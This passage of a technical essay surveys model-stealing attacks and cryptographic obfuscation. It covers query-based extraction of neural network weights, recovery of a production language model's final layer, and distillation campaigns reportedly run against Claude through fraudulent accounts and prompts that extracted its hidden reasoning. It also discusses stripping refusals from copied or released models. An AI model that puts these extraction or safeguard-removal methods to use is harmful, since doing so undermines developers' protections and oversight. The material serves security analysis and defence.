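"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" (2020) describes an attack that copied a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in under an hour with about 3 million (2^21.5) queries. On every input, the copy's output was within 2^−25 (about 3 × 10^−8) of the original's. Copying a network of about 4,000 parameters took about 370,000 queries.

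Finding the signs was the bottleneck because, in the general case, the work grew exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer of 64 neurons has 2^64 possible sign combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed this obstacle with an attack that needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time.

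Both attacks read the network's numerical output, but many classifiers return only a label. Suppose the example network answered "yes" when f is at least 10 and "no" otherwise. The border between the two answers would follow the line 2·x1 − x2 = 4 to the point (18/7, 8/7), where the second neuron switches on, and then follow the line 4·x1 = 9·x2. Someone who sees only labels can find this switching point by tracing the border to its bend.

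*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented a polynomial-time attack that uses only labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that the attack always runs in polynomial time. Neurons that are active on almost every input are hard to recover because they produce almost no bends. Ignoring such a neuron introduces an error that can stop the attack, and finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The 2025 paper proposes recovering these neurons from their interactions with deeper layers. Researchers are still improving label-only attacks, most recently in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

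Almost all of this research assumed that the attacker knew the number of layers and the width of each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. Its attack guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on. One version tries to recover the next layer under each guess. When the guess is too high, the recovered weight vectors end in zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. A second version tests each guess by checking whether certain pairs of inputs give equal outputs, as in the sign test above.

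Shen and colleagues recovered the architecture and parameters of every network they tested. One had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, 10 outputs and about 55,000 parameters. The faster version of the attack took 44 minutes on one server and about 8.4 million queries, while the slower one took two and a half hours and about 13.6 million. On three smaller networks, they gave one version the correct signs instead of making it find them, so those runs were not complete attacks. Even so, an owner of a small ReLU network that returns raw scores should not count on a secret architecture for protection.

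### The distance to a large language model

Networks of this size are tiny compared with frontier language models, which have many billions of parameters, and none of these attacks extracts an exact copy of such a model. Size is not the only obstacle. The 2020 attack takes very small steps between inputs, which is impossible with text because there is nothing halfway between one word and another. The attack also assumes 64-bit arithmetic, and heavy rounding would blur the slopes. It works only for piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, while many language models use smooth ones. This last obstacle may not hold for long, since Shen and colleagues cite attacks from 2026 on networks with non-linear activations.

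ReLU networks that compute pseudorandom functions on whole-number inputs resist every efficient attack of this kind. The polynomial-time attacks must therefore depend on conditions that don't hold for these networks, such as the freedom to submit fractional inputs. But models trained for ordinary tasks aren't designed to have this protection. Carlini and colleagues observe that cryptographers needed decades to build ciphers that withstand chosen queries. Carlini's team would find it "deeply surprising" if neural networks, whose designers don't consider such attacks, withstood them.

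In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used queries to recover the complete final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to changes that don't affect the output, for under $20. This layer converts an internal vector into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary. If the vector has 1,024 numbers, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 fixed lists, however large the vocabulary. An attacker can therefore find the length of the vector, called the model's width, by collecting enough lists of scores and counting how many are linearly independent. The width was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

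These models are old, and the attack reached only one layer. An API provider can respond to such an attack by returning fewer scores or none, but an owner who hands over a program has to decide before release which scores it will return. Leaving out the scores protects only partially if the program chooses its words at random and the recipient supplies the randomness, because running the same prompt 10,000 times is enough to estimate a word's probability to within about one percentage point.

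### Distillation needs no weights

Distillation avoids most of these obstacles because the copy only has to do the same tasks about as well as the original, whereas exact extraction also has to reproduce the original's mistakes. The recipient collects answers from the original model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. The student can have a different architecture and needs only text to learn from.

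AI companies have accused competitors of doing this on a large scale. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. In September, Anthropic reported much larger campaigns. The table shows its counts, with the Zhipu figure taken from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

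| Company | Period | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
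| Zhipu | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI also covers OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

The detailed counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, and outsiders can't check them. The three companies accused in February had not replied to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The number of exchanges is also an imperfect measure of copying. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude for research and development as well as distillation, and that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. If the attributions are correct, the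 volumes show that competitors thought the answers were worth a lot of trouble to get.

Claude's reasoning was a particular target. Anthropic withholds the full text and returns a reference that its servers can look up later. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot saved the references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions. In the earlier campaign, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training another model. A recipient of an obfuscated model could use the prompting and grading methods just as well, without fraudulent accounts.

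### How good the copies are

The evidence for how good the resulting models are is much weaker than the evidence for how many exchanges the campaigns collected. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the competitors' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can produce significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That supports the claim that distillation works, but doesn't show how closely a student model matches its teacher.

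A student model trained on a teacher model's answers will probably differ from the teacher, because training improves the student mainly on the kinds of question that somebody asked. If nobody tests the teacher in a rare language, the student may never acquire the teacher's ability in it. In the extreme case, the teacher behaves unusually only when the prompt contains a long secret string, and the student would almost certainly lack that behaviour.

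But Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either. Anthropic attributes this to the student acquiring general reasoning, which improves its performance on nearly every task. This can happen even if the student lacks some of the teacher's knowledge, because it may already have learned the relevant facts elsewhere. An owner therefore can't assume that an ability is protected just because a recipient never asks about it directly.

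According to Anthropic, safeguards do not transfer when another laboratory distils its models. That laboratory has little reason to collect refusals, so the student model can gain the teacher's abilities without its restrictions.

Even with unlimited queries, distillation requires the recipient to start with a capable student model and have enough computing power to train it. Anthropic argues that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. A recipient who has the program but lacks such chips may be far from able to copy it.

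### The most that obfuscation can protect

Anyone who receives an obfuscated model can run it, so they can do at least as much as someone with the same computing power who can only query the model. Perfect VBB obfuscation would prevent them from learning anything more by reading the program, but a weaker form might not. Obfuscation can therefore prevent at most what the recipient could do with the plain weights but not with queries alone.

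The size of this gap depends on the model and on how hard the gap is to close with queries. A small linear model has almost no gap. For the 55,000-parameter network, closing it took about 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes of computation. For a large language model, the best-documented way to narrow the gap is distillation, which requires a training run and produces an imperfect copy.

In that last case, obfuscation could still hide the exact weights and keep the recipient from modifying them, for example to train away refusals. It could also hide abilities that no feasible query brings out and intermediate reasoning that no prompt makes the program reveal. But a recipient who has trained a good student has that student's weights in plain form and can modify those instead, so obfuscation becomes less useful as the student improves.

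## Functions that can be provably obfuscated

The impossibility theorem rules out a VBB obfuscator that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out obfuscators for particular families. Cryptographers have proved that several families can be obfuscated, some under stated assumptions and some only in idealised models. Most of these programs check an input against a secret condition that almost no input meets.

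### Password checks

A point function outputs 1 on one secret input and 0 on everything else, as a password check does. Programmers usually protect such checks by storing a hash of the password instead of the password. *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) proved that storing the hash is a VBB obfuscation if the hash function is a random oracle.

Suppose α has k bits and the oracle R returns 2k bits. The obfuscated program stores r = R(α), and on input x it outputs 1 if R(x) = r. It errs only if another string has the same hash. There are 2^k − 1 other strings, and each collides with probability 1/2^(2k), so the chance of any error is below 1/2^k.

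The secrecy proof uses a simulator that gives the adversary a random string in place of r and answers the adversary's hash queries. When the adversary asks for the hash of q, the simulator submits q to the point function. If the answer is 0, the simulator returns fresh random bits. If the answer is 1, the adversary has guessed α, and the simulator returns the string it gave the adversary at the start. The adversary's view has the same distribution as it would with the real program, so the error in the VBB inequality is zero.

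A weak password can still be guessed despite the proof. Someone who knows that it is one of 10,000 words can hash them all, but they could also have tried them all through queries.

Two programs with the same password store the same r, so anyone who holds both can tell that the passwords match. Lynn and colleagues fixed this by hashing the password together with a random string, or salt. They also made the program release a secret message β when given the password α. The program stores the salt, the first part of the hash, and β masked with the rest of the hash. Only someone who knows α can compute the rest of the hash and unmask β.

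### Without a random oracle

Real hash functions are not random oracles, and *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) explains why standard cryptographic tools can't simply replace a random oracle. A one-way permutation may reveal the first bit of the password. A pseudorandom generator's output is guaranteed to look random only when the seed is random, but VBB obfuscation must protect every password. A commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, hides too much, because the program must be able to confirm a correct guess.

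Canetti's 1997 construction uses a cyclic group, whose elements are all powers of one element g. In essence, the program contains a random g and g^α, and it tests whether x = α by checking whether g^x equals g^α. The usual assumption about such groups, decisional Diffie-Hellman, is that nobody can efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element when given g, g^a and g^b for random a and b. Canetti needed this to hold even when a is drawn from any distribution that gives each value negligible probability.

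Wee replaced the group with a permutation π of the n-bit strings that is easy to compute, but that no polynomial-size circuit can invert on more than polynomially many strings. Ordinary one-wayness is much weaker because it allows an algorithm to invert a 2^(-n/2) fraction of the strings. Such an algorithm has a negligible chance of success on a random string, but it would still expose 2^(n/2) passwords.

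The program stores 3n random strings and 3n bits. The first bit records whether α and the first random string both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. For each later bit, the program applies π once more and uses the next random string. The simulator contains a list of the passwords about which the adversary learns too much from these bits. It tries each one on the point function and, if one works, runs the adversary on a real obfuscation of that password. Otherwise it runs the adversary on random bits. Wee proved that the list is short by showing that an adversary with a long list could be turned into a circuit that inverts π on too many strings.

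This construction meets a slightly weaker definition than VBB, in which the simulator may grow as the permitted error shrinks. However, obfuscating point functions requires some strong assumption. Wee showed that they cannot be obfuscated if there is a method for deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 that is noticeably faster than exhaustive search. A recipient could use such a method to find the password from the obfuscated program faster than by querying it.

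### Points on a hidden plane

*Obfuscation of Hyperplane Membership* (Canetti, Rothblum and Varia, 2010) obfuscates a program that contains a secret vector a = (a1, …, ad) and outputs 1 on input (x1, …, xd) when a1·x1 + … + ad·xd = 0 modulo a prime p. The inputs that the program accepts form a hyperplane, which is a plane when d = 3.

The obfuscator picks a random generator g of a group with p elements and publishes g^a1, …, g^ad. The recipient raises each published element to the matching coordinate of x and multiplies the results. The product is g^(a1·x1 + … + ad·xd), which equals 1 exactly when x is on the hyperplane.

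For a small example, take the powers of 2 modulo 23. There are 11 of them, because 2^11 = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1, so p = 11. Let g = 2 and a = (3, 5, 2). The published elements are 2^3 = 8, 2^5 = 9 (32 minus 23) and 2^2 = 4.

| Input x | 3·x1 + 5·x2 + 2·x3 modulo 11 | 8^x1 · 9^x2 · 4^x3 modulo 23 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 7) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 6) | 9 | 6 | 0 |
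| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 8 | 0 |

The recipient computes only the third column. The input (1, 1, 6) is one step from a point on the plane, but the recipient cannot tell this from the product 6 without working out that 6 is 2^9. Finding the exponent is easy in a group of 11 elements, but no known method makes it feasible on an ordinary computer in a well-chosen group of about 2^256 elements.

The difficulty of finding exponents is not enough for the security proof, so Canetti and colleagues assume that the published elements help an adversary distinguish two ways of choosing the vector a only if testing points against the hyperplane would also help. They proved that this holds in the generic group model, an idealisation in which algorithms can multiply and compare group elements but can't exploit how a computer represents them. The proof covers any fixed number of dimensions but not a number that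 grows with the security parameter. With two dimensions, only the ratio of a1 to a2 matters, and the program amounts to a point function.

### Patterns and near matches

A pattern with wildcards fixes some bits of the input and leaves the others free. The pattern 1?0?, for example, accepts 1000, 1001, 1100 and 1101. *A Simple Obfuscation Scheme for Pattern-Matching with Wildcards* (Bishop, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2018) obfuscates an n-bit pattern as 2n group elements, one for each possible bit at each position. To test an input, the recipient takes the element for each input bit, raises these elements to public powers and multiplies the results. The product is 1 if the input matches the pattern. Where the pattern requires a particular bit, the element for the opposite bit is random, so an input that doesn't match almost certainly gives a different product.

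Bishop and colleagues proved the scheme secure in the generic group model for suitably distributed patterns. *Obfuscating simple functionalities from knowledge assumptions* (Beullens and Wee, 2019) later reported attacks on the scheme and stronger guarantees for it. No scheme can hide a pattern with too few fixed bits. If only three bits are fixed, one random input in eight matches, and the recipient can flip each bit of a matching input to find which ones are fixed.

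Zobernig (2020), in *Mathematical Aspects of Program Obfuscation*, obfuscates Hamming-distance matching, which tests whether an input differs from a secret string in at most a set number of positions. Fingerprint readers need this tolerance for errors because two readings of the same finger rarely agree on every bit. The security rests on a new assumption, that the modular subset product problem is hard. The problem is to work out which numbers from a list were multiplied together, given only the product's remainder modulo a prime q.

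A small example shows how this can tolerate errors. The four positions of the secret 1011 are assigned the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, and q = 29. The program stores the product of the primes where the secret has a 1, which is 2·5·7 = 70, or 12 modulo 29. For the input 1111, the same calculation gives 210, or 7 modulo 29. Dividing 12 by 7 modulo 29 cancels the primes at the positions that agree and leaves 1/3, so the strings differ only at the second position. For the input 0111, the result is 2/3, so the strings differ at the first two positions. At realistic sizes, the program has to recover the fraction from its value modulo q, which works only when few primes are left in the fraction, meaning that the input has few errors.

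### Comparing the result of any computation

Compute-and-compare programs are a much larger family. Such a program contains a function f and a target y, and it outputs 1 when f(x) = y. The function can be any polynomial-time function. *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) shows how to obfuscate these programs if learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of solving linear equations modulo a number when each equation has a small random error, and cryptographers use it widely.

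Their basic construction writes each output bit of f as a branching program, which moves through a series of layers, using one input bit at each to choose its next state. The obfuscator gives every state a matrix A. For each layer and each value of the input bit, it picks a secret matrix S with small entries, then publishes a matrix C such that A·C ≈ S·A′ whenever that bit value leads from the state with matrix A to the state with matrix A′.

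A recipient multiplies the starting matrix by the published matrices that match their input. The result is approximately S1·S2·…·SL·B, where B is the matrix of the final state. The secret matrices S1, …, SL mask B, so the recipient can't tell which final state they reached. All the branching programs share the same secret matrices, and the obfuscator chooses the final-state matrices so that the ones for the correct bits of y add up to zero. The sum of the results from all the branching programs is therefore small when f(x) = y, with only small errors left, and large otherwise. Wichs and Zirdelis extend the method from branching programs to any polynomial-time f.

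The proof requires y to be hard to predict even for someone who knows f. Under that condition, the obfuscated program hides all partial information about f and y. Goyal, Koppula and Waters (2017) independently found essentially the same construction in *Lockable Obfuscation*. Their version releases a message when the program's result equals a randomly chosen lock value. Without the lock value, the recipient learns only the sizes of the program and the message.

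Wildcard patterns are a special case in which f returns the input bits at the fixed positions and y contains the required bits. f could also be a neural network, but the recipient would learn only whether the network's output equals y.

### Evasive functions

Point functions, hyperplanes, patterns with enough fixed bits and compute-and-compare programs with unpredictable targets are all evasive. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues (2014), in *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions*, call a family of circuits evasive if, for every fixed input x, a randomly chosen circuit C from the family satisfies

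Pr[C(x) = 1] ≤ μ(n),

where μ is negligible. Someone who can only query C will therefore almost certainly see nothing but zeros.

This makes secrecy easier to prove on average over the choice of C. Instead of querying C, the simulator can draw another circuit from the family, obfuscate it and give it to the adversary. If the obfuscator works, the adversary can't distinguish this circuit from an obfuscation of C.

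Publishing a program that seems to output 0 on every input can still be useful because, as Wichs and Zirdelis point out, some users have extra information. For example, someone who knows a password can get the program to output 1. The security guarantee concerns users without such information.

Not all evasive functions can be obfuscated. Barak and colleagues give a family of evasive circuits that no obfuscator can protect if VBB must hold for every member. VBB doesn't guarantee that accepted inputs stay hidden, because it protects yes-or-no facts about the circuit, not whole input strings. But if each circuit accepts only polynomially many inputs, an obfuscator that meets the average-case version of VBB also hides those inputs. An obfuscator that hides every accepted input may still fail to meet that version of VBB, because it can reveal something else about the circuit, such as its first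 bit.

Some functions that are not evasive can also be provably obfuscated. In *Towards a Theory of Special-purpose Program Obfuscation*, Asghar, Galbraith and colleagues (2020) cite an obfuscator by Hohenberger and others for programs that turn messages encrypted for Alice into messages encrypted for Bob. These programs always give useful output, but that output is encrypted, unlike the labels a classifier returns.

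### Why ordinary classifiers fall outside

A linear classifier also contains a hyperplane, but its output shows which side of the hyperplane an input is on. Suppose it outputs "yes" when 3·x1 + 4·x2 ≥ 12. The recipient sets x2 to 0 and finds by binary search that the output changes at x1 = 4. With x1 set to 0, it changes at x2 = 3. The boundary is the straight line through those two points, so the recipient knows the classifier completely. If each input runs from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 0.001, the two searches take about 40 queries.

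Binary search works because the recipient learns from each answer which direction to search next. The obfuscated membership test gives no such direction, because it returns 0 on nearly every input and a hyperplane modulo p does not divide the space into two sides. For a random secret vector, any fixed nonzero input lies on the hyperplane with probability about 1/p. A linear classifier from an ordinary family returns "yes" far more often.

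Lynn and colleagues remark that a single threshold gate is learnable from queries and therefore trivial to obfuscate. This is true of gates that count how many of certain inputs are 1, but a gate with negative weights can be a password check. A linear formula can therefore be evasive if its inputs are bits and its weights encode a secret, though it would be strange to call such a formula a classifier.

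A cat detector is not evasive, even though it rejects almost every random arrangement of pixels. The definition of evasiveness fixes the input and varies the program, and nearly every competent cat detector accepts an ordinary photograph of a cat, which the recipient can easily find. Compute-and-compare obfuscation doesn't help either. If f is a classifier with ten labels and y is "cat", anyone can guess y with at least a one-in-ten chance of being right, so the security proof doesn't apply.

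When a decision tree's features are bits, the path to each leaf is a pattern with wildcards. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at least one leaf receives at least one in 1,000 random inputs, so the tree's common answers are easy to observe. The tree could be evasive only if all such leaves output 0 and the leaves that output 1 lay at the end of long secret paths, in which case it would amount to a list of secret patterns.

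Finite automata, which read an input one symbol at a time and change state according to fixed rules, have the same limitation. Zobernig obfuscates only evasive automata, which cannot be learned from queries, and uses them to search for secret substrings. In the random oracle model, Lynn and colleagues obfuscate a program that tests whether an input matches a regular expression built from hidden strings. The form of the expression is public, but the strings stay secret until someone submits a match.

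### Where a model could contain an evasive function

Part of the program around a classifier might be provably obfuscatable, even though the whole classifier is unlikely to be. Asghar and colleagues argue that developers usually want to protect a particular secret, or "asset", rather than every property of a program. For a model, the asset might be a password that unlocks a feature or a list of inputs that the program should reject.

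Barak and colleagues describe a similar case in ordinary software. A publisher discovers rare inputs that make its program misbehave and releases a patch that blocks them. Anyone who reads the patch learns the inputs and can use them against unpatched machines. Obfuscating the patch could keep the inputs secret. A model's owner could likewise hide a list of blocked prompts that make the model malfunction, provided that attackers can't guess the prompts. If the list instead contains names from a public directory of a million people, anyone who receives the obfuscated list can recover it by testing every name.

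The obfuscated test hides the list, but the recipient can still delete the test and run the model on every input, because the test returns 0 or 1 to the rest of the program, which the recipient controls. The weights also remain in plain form, because the proof covers only the test.

A program that releases a message is harder to bypass because the message is unavailable until someone supplies the right input. If the message were a key that decrypts the weights of a second model, someone without the password could inspect the program without learning those weights. An authorised recipient would still have the weights in plain form once they unlocked the model.

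## Indistinguishability obfuscation and what it would hide in a model

Cryptographers can provably obfuscate password checks and similar functions, but those results don't cover ordinary classifiers. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is meant for every circuit, including any neural network computed with rounded numbers. To cover them all, it drops the requirement that an obfuscated program reveal no more than query access would, which makes it harder to work out what iO would hide in a model.

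### The definition

Barak and colleagues proposed iO in the same paper as their impossibility theorem. An obfuscator O that preserves behaviour and increases size at most polynomially is an indistinguishability obfuscator if, for every efficient adversary A, there is a negligible function α such that

|Pr[A(O(C1)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C2)) = 1]| ≤ α(k)

for any two circuits C1 and C2 that have the same size k and give the same output on every input. Suppose the owner tosses a coin, obfuscates C1 or C2 accordingly, and gives the result to a recipient who already has both originals. The recipient's chance of naming the right one is at most 1/2 + α(k)/2.

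The counterexample to VBB obfuscation doesn't affect this definition. An adversary can extract the counterexample program's secret strings from any runnable copy, however it was obfuscated. But two versions of the program, C1 and C2, with the same behaviour contain the same strings, so an adversary who extracts them still can't tell which version the owner obfuscated.

An inefficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists. Given a circuit C of size k, it goes through all circuits of that size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as C. Equivalent circuits of the same size therefore have identical obfuscations. The search takes exponential time with known methods, but it would be fast if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Proving that efficient iO is impossible would therefore also prove that P ≠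 NP, a major open problem in mathematics.

The same obfuscator shows how weak the definition is. Given the rounded network with three binary inputs described earlier, an indistinguishability obfuscator could publish x1 AND (x2 OR x3), which anyone can read, and still satisfy the definition.

### As good as any other obfuscator

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) describes the guarantee more usefully. It calls an obfuscator best-possible if anything someone can efficiently learn from O(C1), they could also learn from the plain text of any equivalent circuit C2 of the same size. The obfuscated program may still leak a great deal, but only information that every such circuit also leaks.

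"On Best-Possible Obfuscation" (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) proves that every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O is best-possible, meaning that an obfuscated program reveals nothing that couldn't be learned efficiently from any program of the same size and function as the original. Let C1 and C2 be two programs of the same size that compute the same function, and suppose an efficient algorithm L learns something from O(C1). Someone who has only C2 can obfuscate it and run L on O(C2). The result must look the same as L's result on O(C1), because otherwise L would help to distinguish the two obfuscated programs.

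A program that hides a secret well is usually larger than the original, so the owner first has to pad the original with useless gates. Let C be the plain model, and let C* be an equivalent program of size m that hides the answer to some yes-or-no question about C. Let P be C padded to size m.

1. P and C* have the same size and behaviour, so any efficient adversary gives nearly the same answers on O(P) as on O(C*).
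2. The obfuscator is public and efficient, so anyone who holds C* can compute O(C*).
3. An adversary who could answer the question from O(P) could therefore answer it from C*, which contradicts the assumption that C* hides the answer.

The owner doesn't have to find C*. For example, if LWE is hard, an owner can get the protection of Wichs and Zirdelis's construction without using it, by padding a plain compute-and-compare program sufficiently and applying iO.

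But the owner has to pad the model to at least the size of the smallest program that hides the secret. If that program has 10^12 gates, padding the model to 10^11 gates does not guarantee that the secret stays hidden. The argument also fails for the obfuscator that searches through all circuits, because the second step would take exponential time.

The protection can hold only against adversaries with limited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that if an efficient obfuscator made equivalent programs nearly indistinguishable even to adversaries with unlimited time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, and most complexity theorists think such a collapse is unlikely. The result holds even for obfuscators that handle only very simple logical formulas.

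### Two networks with the same behaviour

The network used earlier to demonstrate weight extraction has two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + 3·x2 − 6)

f = 3·h1 − 2·h2 + 4

A second network has the neurons in the opposite order, with one scaled by 2 and the other by 3:

g1 = ReLU(2·x1 + 6·x2 − 12)

g2 = ReLU(6·x1 − 3·x2 − 6)

f = −g1 + g2 + 4

Since g1 = 2·h2 and g2 = 3·h1, the outputs always agree:

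| Input (x1, x2) | h1, h2 | g1, g2 | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 4, 0 | 0, 12 | 16 |
| (4, 1) | 5, 1 | 2, 15 | 17 |
| (7, 2) | 10, 7 | 14, 30 | 20 |

If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 15, the owner can write both networks as circuits with no rounding. The circuits will probably differ in size, so the owner pads the smaller one. iO then hides which network the owner started from. A recipient can't tell whether the first neuron's weight for x2 was −1 or 6, or which neuron came first.

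None of this is worth much to the owner, because the recipient can still use queries to recover both neurons up to order and scale. In this example, iO hides only differences that don't affect the model's behaviour.

Rescaling can also change a network's output if the weights are then rounded. In the three-input network from the start, suppose the owner halves 0.73, 0.27 and −0.24, doubles 1.04 to compensate, and then rounds everything to the nearest quarter. The input (0, 1, 1) now gives 1, but the original network, rounded the same way, gives 0. The two circuits disagree on only one of the eight possible inputs, but that is enough for the definition of iO not to cover them.

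### What an owner could count on

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides anything that the owner could delete from a model without changing its outputs. Suppose an X-ray classifier contains leftover neurons that estimate the patient's age but don't affect the diagnosis. The same classifier without those neurons, padded to the same size, behaves identically. Its obfuscation contains no trace of them, and a recipient can't tell it apart from the obfuscation of the original, so they can't find the neurons there either. iO would also stop someone from smuggling private records out of a training environment by encoding them in the order of the neurons, because that order doesn't affect the outputs.

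Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would also erase any identifying mark that leaves the model's function unchanged. One such mark is the order of the neurons in a layer. A layer of 64 neurons has enough possible orders to encode almost 296 bits, so an owner could trace leaks by giving each recipient a differently ordered copy. Barak and colleagues proved that if efficient iO exists, and the size of a marked program depends only on the size of the original, no such marking scheme can work reliably, because anyone can remove the mark by obfuscating the program. A mark that changes the answer on one secret input avoids this problem, and they suggest that obfuscation could help to hide it.

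Indistinguishability obfuscation does not protect any secret, including a model's weights, that can be efficiently computed from every equivalent program of the relevant size. Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example using ordered decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the input bits in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram of this kind, and any other diagram for the function can be efficiently reduced to it. Publishing the smallest diagram is therefore best-possible obfuscation among such diagrams. But if the function is a password check that accepts only 1011, the path to "accept" reveals the password. No ordered decision diagram could hide it, although another kind of program might.

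A trained network could be in the same position. If someone found an efficient way to turn any program for a network's function back into a compact network, iO would hide nothing that the compact network reveals. For the guarantee to protect the weights, two things would have to be true:

- Queries must not be enough to recover the weights. Small ReLU networks that return raw scores already fail this test.
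- At least one equivalent program must hide the weights from an efficient reader, and it must be small enough for the owner to pad the model to its size.

The second condition doesn't follow from the first. An owner can add the counterexample of Barak and colleagues to a classifier so that every runnable copy reveals the weights, even though queries don't. Proving the second condition would probably require identifying a hiding program for a whole family of networks, which is close to building a special-purpose obfuscator for that family.

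The same test applies to a model's refusals. Suppose a program checks each prompt against a filter, returns a fixed refusal if the prompt matches, and otherwise runs the model. Anyone who receives the plain program can delete the filter. iO prevents this only if some equivalent program of practical size doesn't let a reader recover the withheld answers. That program would have to match the model on every permitted prompt without revealing how the model would answer forbidden ones. It is unclear whether such a program exists when the permitted and withheld answers depend on the same general knowledge.

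Hiding training data is harder to guarantee, because removing a patient's record and retraining would usually change some of the model's outputs, and iO directly guarantees nothing about two models that behave differently. Barak and colleagues partly filled this gap. They proved that padding any two programs of equal size and then applying iO makes them at least about as hard to distinguish as any other obfuscator would, provided the size of that obfuscator's output depends only on the size of its input. This result only compares iO with other obfuscators and doesn't establish that any of them hides the record.

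### Ideal obfuscation with an oracle

*The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes iO's guarantees as weak and unintuitive. It lists machine-learning models among the natural uses for stronger obfuscation, because a model's parameters could leak sensitive training data. The paper's target, ideal obfuscation, requires a single simulator that can imitate the entire obfuscated program using only queries to the original. Ordinary programs can't meet this standard for any function that is hard to learn from queries. The paper meets it for all circuits by letting the obfuscated program consult an oracle.

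The pseudorandom oracle performs two operations. The obfuscator chooses a key k for a pseudorandom function F, submits it to the oracle and receives a public label h, called a handle. Anyone can then submit h with an input x to the oracle and receive F(k, x). The obfuscator knows k and can use the code of F inside other programs, while the recipient has only h.

The construction also uses functional encryption, in which a decryption key for a function f reveals f(x) from an encryption of x and nothing else about x. In simplified form, the recipient gets h, one decryption key and a ciphertext that contains the circuit C and the key k. To compute C(01), the recipient proceeds one input bit at a time:

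1. Decrypting the first ciphertext gives two more, one for inputs that start with 0 and one for inputs that start with 1. F masks both, so the recipient asks the oracle for the value that removes the mask.
2. Decrypting the ciphertext for 0 gives masked ciphertexts for 00 and 01, and the recipient asks the oracle to unmask these too.
3. Decrypting the ciphertext for 01 gives a masked copy of C(01), which needs a third oracle answer.

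The recipient can't compute any output without querying the oracle. In the security proof, the simulator acts as the oracle and can see which input the recipient is evaluating. It queries C on that input and chooses its final answer so that removing the mask gives the correct output, so the simulated ciphertexts don't need to contain C.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the attack in that theorem runs the obfuscated program inside another program, gate by gate, which it can't do when some steps are calls to an outside oracle. A random oracle also involves outside calls, but Canetti, Kalai and Paneth showed how to remove them by recording common answers and building them into the program. That doesn't work here because each new input needs oracle values that match masks already determined by k, and answers recorded on other inputs don't supply them.

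To release a real program, the owner must replace the oracle with something that runs on the recipient's machine. Jain and colleagues suggest a standard hash function, SHA-3, applied to k followed by x, with k as the public handle. The program is then an ordinary circuit again, so the attack works on the contrived counterexample whichever hash function the owner chooses.

Jain and colleagues argue that the construction should still be secure for natural programs. Widely used signature and encryption schemes already rely on treating hash functions as ideal, and they consider it no "crazier" to assume ideal obfuscation. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the construction is secure for any particular model. If the hash-based version hid a model's weights, the best-possible theorem implies that sufficiently padded iO would hide them too. Jain and colleagues say it is "not clear"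 whether iO can replace ideal obfuscation in applications more generally.

### Obfuscating a network and getting a network back

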